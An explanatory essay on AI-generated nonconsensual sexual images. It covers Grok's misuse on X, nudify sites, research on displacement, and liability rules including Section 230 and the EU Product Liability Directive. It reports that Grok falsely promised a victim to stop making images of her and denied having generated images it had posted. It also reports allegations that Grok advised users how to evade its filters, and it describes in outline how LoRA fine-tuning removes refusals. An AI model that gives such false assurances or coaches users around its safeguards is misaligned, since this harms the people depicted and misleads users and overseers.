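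Decisions have taken much longer. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But according to Simmons & Simmons, Ofcom's investigation covers how X handled illegal content, not the making of the pictures, because the offence of creating such an image was not yet in force. Ofcom published an update in October, *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

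The European Commission's investigation was still open on December 3. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess its services' risks every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. She also questions whether the EU needed its new ban on nudification systems when it had not finished enforcing an existing law.

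X restricted Grok within two weeks of the first investigation, long before any regulator could have fined it. Publicity and national blocks may therefore have influenced the company more than the prospect of a penalty. If the investigations end without a penalty, other companies will have less reason to test their safeguards before release.

Individuals have sued too. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January, alleging negligence. She said Grok had told her it would stop producing images of her and had then produced more explicit ones, according to Landers, Cuevas and Craig in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*. A chatbot can write such a promise without any change to the system. Vergnolle also cites a claim that xAI lacked "industry-standard guardrails" and an accusation that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse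 material. xAI is suing to overturn Minnesota's law on nudification tools.

### Why open-weight models keep few safeguards

xAI could restrict Grok because it runs Grok on its own computers. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out the separate filters, but has to change the model's parameters to undo trained refusals or to teach it what its developer kept out of the training data.

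A technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes those changes cheap. A model's parameters are stored in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original table, W, as it is and adds a correction, which it gets by multiplying two much narrower tables, B and A:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 1,000 columns, so together they contain 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The user trains only these, and a few photographs can be enough to teach the model one person's face or body.

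A skilled person who removes a model's safeguard can share the change as a small file, which thousands of unskilled people can then download and add to their own copies of the model. Model-sharing sites make these files easy to find, and they host most of the nearly 35,000 models that imitate real people. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 467 posts that mentioned one such site, most of them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A site that removes a model can stop new downloads, but it can't delete the copies people already have.

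### Nudify sites

Nudify sites let people make fake nude images without downloading a model. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 such sites, which together had over 40 million unique visitors a month, though someone who used several sites would be counted more than once. Some sites charged as little as $1 a picture.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a test of ten sites using a realistic AI-generated photograph, to avoid using a real person's image without consent. None rejected the photograph because of its content. Eight started undressing the person pictured without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. At least two sent photographs to a model they labeled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the labels are right, people who don't know how to run a model themselves can still use one that its developer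 no longer controls.

People who work on online safety doubt that closing individual nudify sites is enough to stop misuse. Lakatos and Mantzarlis' *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports that moderation, lawsuits and regulation closed some sites, but that the industry as a whole adapted and proved "remarkably resilient".

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Landers and colleagues that effective safeguards are hard to build, even for a company acting in good faith, because users find inventive ways around them. She added that American law has no exception for developers who test whether their models can produce illegal images. Developers therefore can't search for weaknesses as freely as people who misuse the models do, and she wants Congress to protect good-faith testing.

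### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what happened on other sites after MrDeepfakes, a leading website for sexual deepfakes, closed. MrDeepfakes shut down on May 5, 2025, after a service provider dropped it permanently. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, and the study treated the vote and the shutdown as a single event. It tracked three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. One was 4chan, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro called the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

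To estimate what would have happened without the event, they used a method called synthetic control. For each section with sexual fakes, they found a weighted mix of the same forum's other pornography sections whose weekly activity had closely matched it before the event. The estimated effect in a later week is:

effect = actual posts − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

The weights, w₁, w₂ and so on, are never negative and add up to 1.

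On average, Website A's deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than the mix predicted, and 111 more newly active contributors. Website B's section for AI-generated images had 103 more posts a week, but its "Fakes" and "Celebrities" sections showed no significant change. The requests board on 4chan had 3,294 more posts a week. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from threads on that board and classified 86.1% as requests for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

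This is good evidence that neither the vote nor the closure reduced activity on these forums, but weaker evidence that people moved to them from MrDeepfakes. Website A's increase began in mid-March, weeks before the vote, and the researchers did not follow individual users between sites. Better AI generators could also have increased posting in the deepfake sections, and a comparison with other kinds of pornography can't control for that.

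The sizes of the sites also suggest that the increase had another cause. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a total of 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, an average of about 134 a week over its seven years. Website A alone gained more than five times as many, so MrDeepfakes users can't account for most of the increase unless that site had become far busier toward the end.

The study also ended before the Take It Down Act's removal rules took effect, and the researchers saw no sign that the forums were taking anything down. They measured how people reacted to a new law and the loss of one site, not to steady enforcement.

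Older cases suggest that closing a community can push its users elsewhere. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community in 2018. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe the wider research on bans as mixed, because some bans have reduced harmful activity on the platform that imposed them.

### Whether extra effort prevents harm

People who favor safeguards reply that most misusers take the easiest route, so a safeguard can prevent a lot of harm even if alternatives exist, because many misusers won't look for them.

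The Grok episode supports this in part. Nudify sites were already popular before December 2025. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten of them in October 2025. Even so, hundreds of thousands of requests appeared on X once users could get a picture by typing one line under a photograph. Some of the people who sent them had probably never looked for a nudify site. Others were still sending requests to @Grok in March, after it had apparently stopped complying.

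Unlike a nudify site, Grok also replied under the woman's own post, where she and her followers would see the picture. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that public humiliation was a common motive. Someone who uses a nudify site has to post the picture from his own account, which makes him easier to ban or report.

But switching to another tool takes little extra effort. Anyone who can tag @Grok can upload a photograph to a site that turns it into a nude for free. They can also ask on 4chan, where other users make the pictures and earn praise as "wizards". Someone with a grudge against a woman is unlikely to give up because one generator blocked the request.

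Safeguards on a large generator therefore probably prevent much casual and public misuse, but they will rarely stop someone determined to make a fake of one person. The student needs protection from both, and a safeguard on Grok mainly protects her from casual misusers.

Visit counts for nudify sites aren't enough to determine how many people moved there. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports 161 million visits to the ten most popular sites from December 2025 to February 2026, or about 54 million a month. Mantzarlis reports more than 38 million visits in October 2026. Each count covers a different group of sites, so neither the jump from Indicator's 10 million nor the later fall is a reliable trend.

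Researchers could better test whether safeguards move misuse elsewhere by comparing Malaysia and Indonesia, which blocked Grok on known dates, with the many similar countries that didn't. If visits to nudify sites rose in those two countries just after the blocks and stayed level elsewhere, many misusers had moved to those sites. If visits didn't rise, the blocks probably prevented more misuse than they displaced.

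### App stores, hosts, payment services and advertising

If misusers move to nudify sites, other companies can make those sites harder to find or run. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue worked out how people reached the ten most popular ones, which suggests where each kind of company could help:

| How visitors arrived | Share of visits | Who could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, such as by typing the address | 52.5% | Hosts and domain registrars |
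| Unpaid search results | 25.0% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% | The websites with the links |
| Social media | 3.6% | Social networks |
| Display advertising | 2.7% | Advertising companies |

Advertising accounted for 2.7% of visits, or 4.39 million in three months. This may be an undercount, since people who first saw a site in an advertisement may later have returned directly. Advertisements also reach people who weren't looking for a nudify tool. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for these tools on Meta's services in 2025. Meta bans such advertisements, but Mantzarlis found more in December 2026.

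App stores have shown that they can act against nudify apps. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could easily find these apps in both Apple's and Google's stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. This stops teenagers who look only in app stores, but others can still find nudify tools through a browser.

Many of the sites rely on the same providers. Cloudflare delivered or protected 104 of the 181, and Vercel served 28. There is no indication that either company knew what the sites were for. Many of the sites also belong to the same operators, who keep spare addresses in case they lose one. If one host drops a site, it may just move to another, so several hosts would have to act together. But moving isn't always easy, since the loss of one provider ended MrDeepfakes.

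Payment companies could cut off the sites' income. References to Square appeared on 39 of the sites, to Stripe on at least 25 and to PayPal on 20, although the researchers didn't check whether the sites could take payments through them. Some sites offer a normal card checkout but convert the payment into cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for card companies to spot. One recruits people to accept customers' money through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and pass it on. These workarounds are less convenient, so they may put off some customers, but they don't affect those who only want the free picture.

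Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Targeted and Ignored* that sexual deepfakes depicted or were associated with about one in six women in the European Parliament. They also found that most of the harm comes from small sites, often outside the EU. The EU's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. They want EU law to make app stores, payment services, hosts and domain registrars check whom they serve, and they want the nudification ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

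On December 2, 2026, the day the ban took effect, the European Commission formally requested information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how nudify apps reach people through their services and what they have done to limit it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported for the technology news site The Next Web. The requests are not findings that any of them broke the law. Search may be the most useful place to start, since it accounts for a quarter of visits. The Commission did not send requests to hosts or payment companies.

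That morning, nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still available in Germany and Italy. The tenth, which is governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, though the sites had months to prepare for it.

Regulators will also have trouble proving that a site breaks the law. Many sites ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photograph consented, and a test with an AI-generated face can't show that a site would undress a real woman who hadn't consented. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploads, or letting investigators legally test the sites with photographs donated by real people.

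## Who can prevent harm at least cost, and who should pay when prevention fails

Every measure against misuse takes somebody's money or time, whether a regulator tests nudify sites or an artist spends an evening cloaking her portfolio. Economists who study accident law would place responsibility on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

### The least-cost avoider

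The idea comes from *The Costs of Accidents*, a 1970 book by the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book in fifty years on the theory of tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm. Calabresi wanted the law to keep down the combined cost of accidents and of efforts to prevent them. If a $100 precaution would prevent $1,000 of harm, somebody should take it, preferably whoever can do so most cheaply.

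*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) describes two barges on course to collide. Only one has to turn, so any effort by the other is wasted.

Taken literally, the test places the burden on the misuser. The classmate can prevent the fake nude by not asking for it, which costs him nothing. But he can already be punished under the law, and many misusers ignore that threat or never face it. The useful comparison is therefore among the other parties, who could stop the misusers whom the threat doesn't deter.

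### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a million people have photographs online, and in one year misusers make 10,000 attempts to turn someone's photograph into a fake nude. All figures in this example are invented.

Of the million people, 50,000 cloak their photographs. Each person spends $20 in time and computing, for a total of $1 million. If misusers pick their targets without regard to cloaks, 5% of the 10,000 attempts, or 500, involve a cloaked photograph. The cloak works half the time, so it prevents 250 cases at a cost of $4,000 per case.

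Platforms spend $5 million and catch 40% of the fakes, or 4,000. Each fake has done half its harm by the time platforms catch it, so catching 4,000 is equivalent to preventing 2,000, at a cost of $2,500 each.

Developers spend $4 million on safeguards that block 80% of the attempts, or 8,000. Some of the blocked misusers succeed with another tool. If d is the share who do (displacement), then:

cost per case prevented = $4,000,000 / (8,000 × (1 − d))

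| Measure | Total cost | Cases prevented | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaking by 5% of people | $1 million | 250 | $4,000 |
| Platform action | $5 million | 2,000 | $2,500 |
| Developer safeguards, 50% displacement | $4 million | 4,000 | $1,000 |
| Developer safeguards, 80% displacement | $4 million | 1,600 | $2,500 |
| Developer safeguards, 90% displacement | $4 million | 800 | $5,000 |

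Prevention by developers is by far the cheapest option at 50% displacement and costs the same as prevention by platforms at 80%. Above 87.5%, it costs more than even cloaks. Nobody has measured displacement well enough to say which row applies to real generators.

The ranking also depends on costs that don't appear in company accounts. Suppose the safeguards also refuse four million harmless edits, and each refusal costs the user a dollar's worth of time and annoyance. The total cost is then $8 million, and developers tie with platforms at 60% displacement instead of 80%. Platforms' costs would also rise if they took down many lawful posts.

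These measures differ from the two barges because each catches cases the others miss. At 50% displacement, 6,000 fakes remain after developers have acted. If platforms spend their $5 million and catch 40% of those, they prevent the equivalent of 1,200 more cases, at about $4,170 each. That spending is worthwhile if a fake does $10,000 of harm, but not if it does $3,000. Choosing a single least-cost avoider would rule out the platforms' precaution in both cases.

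The ranking would differ for other kinds of misuse. An employee can stop an impersonation fraud with a phone call that costs almost nothing, so the least-cost avoider may well be the company that holds the money. In style mimicry, a platform has no practical way to tell whether an artist agreed to the imitation, so prevention depends on the artist cloaking her work and the developer choosing what to train on.

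### Who profits, who agreed, and who does the work

The party that can prevent harm most cheaply may not deserve to bear the cost. If a better cloak cost $1 instead of $20, cloaking in the example would prevent each case for $200, less than any other measure. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa explain that if a court builds the least-cost test into negligence law and the victim is the least-cost avoider, the other side owes no care and she bears the loss. The student would get no compensation because she hadn't cloaked her graduation photograph, even though a classmate chose to make a fake nude from it and a company may have sold him the tool.

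One reason to reject that result is that the company profits and she doesn't. xAI sold access to Grok's image tools through subscriptions costing between $8 and $300 a month, according to the complaint in a proposed class action, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026). The plaintiff's lawyers call the two weeks when every X user could make images a free trial. During the scandal, X's head of product said the network had seen record engagement, according to Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026), though the engagement may have had other causes. Profit matters for incentives as well as fairness, because a company that keeps the revenue while strangers suffer the harm has little reason to pay for safeguards.

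Consent matters too, because someone who uses Grok accepts its terms and can stop at any time, while the person in the photograph may have agreed to nothing. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI has nevertheless tried to hold three of the four plaintiffs in the class action to X's terms of service, which require lawsuits to be heard in northern Texas, because they clicked a "Got it" button. The fourth plaintiff, who is not alleged to be an X user, alleges that her father used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a child. Cloaking her social media photographs would not have helped, since a parent usually has the originals.

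A duty of self-protection would also fall unevenly. In *Defective by Design*, Baldocchi cites a 2023 estimate that 99% of the people targeted in deepfake pornography were women. If people at risk of being targeted had to cloak their pictures, women and girls would do nearly all the work.

Victims already do a lot of work after the harm occurs. The South Carolina woman who brought the class action posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on January 2, 2026. The next morning she found that Grok had posted a version of her in a revealing bikini. She says she reported it several times a day, that X removed it on the third day after more than 100 people had seen it, and that she lost about five hours' pay. When she complained to Grok, it replied that it couldn't generate images.

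Self-protection is still reasonable, just as it is reasonable to pay for door locks. But a burglary victim who left a window open still has a claim against the burglar, and lawmakers can likewise support cloaking tools without holding it against victims who didn't use them. Cloaking may also just move the harm to somebody else. If half of the 250 misusers whom cloaks stopped in the example targeted an uncloaked classmate instead, cloaking would prevent only 125 cases, at a cost of $8,000 each.

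### Negligence and strict liability

However the work of prevention is divided, some fakes will get through, and the law has to decide who pays for the harm they cause. The two most prominent standards, according to Harvard's *Legal Theory*, are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful.

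Economists compare strict liability and negligence by looking at how much a company would choose to spend on care under each rule. If the company spends x, harm of size h occurs with probability p(x), and society is best off when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A strictly liable company pays both parts of that sum, so it has a reason to minimize it. A negligence rule can have the same effect if the court sets the required level of care correctly, because the company will spend that much to avoid paying damages.

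Suppose each fake in the example does $3,000 of harm. The developer's $4 million in safeguards reduces the fakes made with its own tool from 10,000 to 2,000, and the harm from $30 million to $6 million. Either rule gives the developer good reason to spend the money. But once it has done so, it owes nothing under negligence for the remaining $6 million, and the 2,000 people harmed have no claim against it.

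The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects whether a company keeps a feature at all. If photo editing brings in $8 million a year, a careful developer earns $4 million under negligence and keeps the feature. Under strict liability it loses $2 million and may drop it. Dropping the feature is better if people mostly use it to make fake nudes of classmates, but worse if millions of people use it to restore family photographs and would have paid more for it.

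Neither rule deals well with displacement, because liability rewards a company for getting misuse off its own service even if the misuse continues elsewhere. The developer saves $24 million in possible damages by driving away 8,000 misusers, but if 4,000 of them make the same pictures elsewhere, society saves only $12 million.

### Whether Section 230 protects a model's output

In the United States, a company may avoid both rules if Section 230, the platform immunity law, applies. The law covers only information "provided by another information content provider" (quoted in Reason). A user's post clearly qualifies, but a picture that the company's own model made at a user's request is harder to classify.

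The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* points out that nobody clearly fits this definition when a model produces the content. The user asked for the content but didn't control the result, the developer built the model but didn't generate that response, and the model isn't a legal person.

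Several prominent experts think Section 230 does not protect Grok's pictures. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the law, says it doesn't cover them, according to Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*. In The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm*, the law professor Mary Anne Franks bases her argument on the law's phrase "in part". She says a company loses its immunity if it merely contributed to the content, and that Grok easily did.

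The closest rulings so far concern advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes two rulings that Judge Richard Seeborg issued in federal court in Northern California on March 24, 2026. Both cases arose from fraudulent advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Meta's services.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had been deceived by scam advertisements alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the text and images for the scammers. Judge Seeborg refused to apply Section 230, reasoning that even if the scammers had inspired the wording, it was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose likenesses the scammers had used in fake endorsements complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed that case because the scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements.

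The *Bouck* investors lost anyway. In June, Seeborg ruled that if Meta had helped make the false statements, their claims were securities claims, which a federal law barred them from bringing under state law. His reasoning on AI doesn't bind other judges, and it was preliminary because he had to assume the allegations were true.

If they do follow it, a victim will have a better chance of suing a company for making a fake than for spreading it, even when the same company did both. A social network that hosts a fake made with someone else's generator would keep its immunity. A network that uses AI only to moderate posts would also keep it, judging by a 2024 ruling for X cited in *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In an August 2026 follow-up, the firm advised companies to keep features that generate new content clearly separate from those that recommend users' posts.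 No court appears to have ruled yet on whether Section 230 protects xAI.

### The design-defect claims against xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. It faces more than a dozen lawsuits from individuals over sexual images made with Grok, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026). Ashley St. Clair's suit alleges negligence, as well as defects in Grok's design, manufacture and marketing, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). xAI responded by suing her in Texas, alleging that she broke X's terms by suing in New York.

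In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the company sold a product that was not reasonably safe and that the design was a substantial factor in her injury. Baldocchi explains that the jury weighs the product's usefulness against its dangers. The theory appeals to deepfake victims because it treats Grok as a defective product rather than a publisher.

The lawyers in the class action allege four defects: Grok did not check for consent before sexualizing someone, it made the images, it posted them publicly, and it could not delete its own posts when the person pictured asked. They also argue that xAI could have used safer designs at reasonable cost. They say Google and OpenAI filter sexual material out of their training data and check finished images before users see them. xAI, by contrast, published instructions telling Grok that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content"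 unless told otherwise.

This is close to a least-cost argument, and a strong one if the facts hold up, since competitors were already paying for the same precautions. Its weakest part may be the repeated claim that with each safeguard the images "would never have been created". Some users would have gone to a nudify site instead, though they would then have had to post the results themselves. The lawyers therefore have an easier case about the publication of the images than about their creation.

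A federal judge has refused to pause the class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but has not ruled on the claims themselves.

On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok, using consumer protection laws to accuse SpaceX and its subsidiaries of misleading people about Grok's safeguards. Virginia also alleges that for Musk's companies, weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) reports that willful violations can bring penalties of up to $2,500 each in Virginia and $25,000 each in Oregon. These penalties may deter the company, but they would not automatically compensate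 the people in the sexual images.

X's safety team replied that people had made the images "by deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and working hard to get around its safeguards. Virginia's investigators say that Grok's responses included advice on which words to avoid. xAI has also begun suing users, starting in July 2026 with a South Carolina man who allegedly generated child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). A court could find both the man and xAI at fault, so the suit doesn't settle whether Grok was defective.

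### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make product liability clearer for European victims by treating software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers only products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so it won't help the people whom Grok users digitally undressed in January.

Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove the company was careless. She also doesn't have to be a customer, which matters to someone who only appears in a photograph. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company can't reduce what it owes because a third party, such as the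 classmate, contributed to the harm.

The main obstacle is that the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. A student diagnosed with depression after the fake spreads may have a claim, but one who is humiliated and frightened without a diagnosis probably doesn't, because an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as an illustrator's lost commissions or the money a company wires to an impostor.

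Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A nudify site that charges for pictures could be liable even if it runs a free model, but its victims would have to find the operator and collect from it.

### What each rule leaves unpaid

| Rule | Who may pay | Harms likely to go uncompensated |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company that took too little care | Fakes that got past reasonable safeguards |
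| US design defect | A company that could have chosen a safer design | Purely financial losses, such as lost commissions |
| Revised EU directive | The maker of a defective product, careful or not | Humiliation without a diagnosis, financial losses |
| Take It Down Act | Nobody (it provides no damages for victims) | All of the victim's losses |

Privacy and defamation laws fill some of the gaps, though not reliably. The British lawmaker Jess Asato is suing SpaceX over sexualized images of her, and the company argues that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach anyone's privacy. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill the US Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims collect $150,000 to $250,000 from individuals who knowingly make or distribute sexual fakes, an amount few teenagers could pay.

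A court can divide liability among several parties. Suppose it values the student's losses at $100,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the classmate, 30% to the developer and 20% to the platform. If each pays only its own share and the classmate has no money, the student recovers $50,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from any one of them, and that party can then try to recover the others' shares. The developer will object to paying for a teenager's choices as well as its own, but if it doesn't pay the classmate's share, the student has to absorb that loss even though she was not at fault.

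If Section 230 protects the platform, the victim of a fake can't collect from it. If a classmate made the fake at home with an open-weight model, the classmate may be the only one she can sue.

### China's division of tasks

Lawmakers can also divide the work in advance. China has done so for labels since September 1, 2025, when its rules on labeling AI-generated content took effect. They give separate tasks to four groups:

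- **Generators** must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead people, and a hidden one to the file's metadata.
- **Platforms** must check the metadata of what users upload and tell viewers when it identifies the content as generated.
- **App stores** must ask whether an app generates content and, if it does, check how it labels the results.
- **Users** must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label.

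China requires platforms to label files according to the evidence that they are AI-generated. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform must say so. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the file to be AI-generated, the platform must say that it may be. If neither is present but the platform finds other signs of AI, it must label the file as suspected. California only requires platforms to report what the provenance data shows. China's approach catches more unmarked fakes, but it also puts more authentic pictures at risk of being mislabeled because of a detector's mistake.

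A user can ask the company that runs a generator for a file without the visible label. The company may agree if it first makes the user accept responsibility for labeling the file, and it must keep a record for at least six months. This leaves some room for honest uses, such as film production, while making it harder for people who misuse the file to hide from the authorities. But anonymous satirists also have to trust the company and the government with their names.

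China's internet regulator has enforced the rules largely through campaigns against accounts and posts. In February 2026 it announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a drive against unlabeled AI content. Users can therefore be punished for ignoring the rules, but these totals can't be used to work out how many people comply without knowing how much unlabeled content remains. The rules also give the student no compensation.

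### Whether a duty shared by all is carried by none

Critics of shared responsibility say that each party will leave preventing harm to the others. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that this problem, which they call the "tragedy of common safety", can happen even when everyone is rational and able to pay.

In another invented case, either a developer or a platform could prevent $100,000 of harm by spending $60,000. If the harm occurs, a court will hold liable whichever had the lower prevention costs, but neither knows the other's costs, so each sees an even chance of having to pay. Doing nothing therefore costs each of them $50,000 on average, which is less than the $60,000 needed to act. Neither acts, because each would pay the whole cost of a worthwhile precaution while half of the expected benefit went to the other.

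Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that fines work better than lawsuits here, because a regulator can fine a company for skipping a precaution whether or not anyone was hurt. If the platform faced a $70,000 fine for failing to screen uploads, it would spend the $60,000 on screening whatever the developer did. They acknowledge that their model assumes an ideal regulator and ignores problems such as companies gaining influence over the agency that regulates them.

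They also consider letting whoever takes the precaution recover its cost from the others who benefit. A platform that screened out fakes could then bill the developers whose models had made them, if the files still had a mark that identified the generator. An artist might be able to bill a developer for the hours she spends cloaking her work, though she would have trouble proving which developer she had protected it from.

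The objection therefore works best against a vague, shared duty, such as a general obligation to protect people from deepfakes. It is weaker against rules like China's, because an app store that skips its check can't defend itself by saying that platforms check too.

In August 2025, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues asked 960 people in the United States who should address the potential harms of generative AI. Their paper, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), reports that 29.5% favored joint responsibility and 11.6% named end users. The earlier research it reviews is mixed. In one survey, Americans assigned more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations, while another study found that people mostly blamed developers or users when an algorithm caused harm.

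These opinions are a weak guide to who should pay for a fake nude. The participants had read short scenarios, mostly about everyday chatbot use, such as a chatbot inventing a law or suggesting a recipe with nuts to someone with an allergy. They rarely brought up malicious use themselves. About 93% used generative AI, so the sample included few people who never use the tools but might be pictured in a fake. And someone who favors joint responsibility may want companies to pay and users to behave decently, or may want everyone, including the student, to pay a share.
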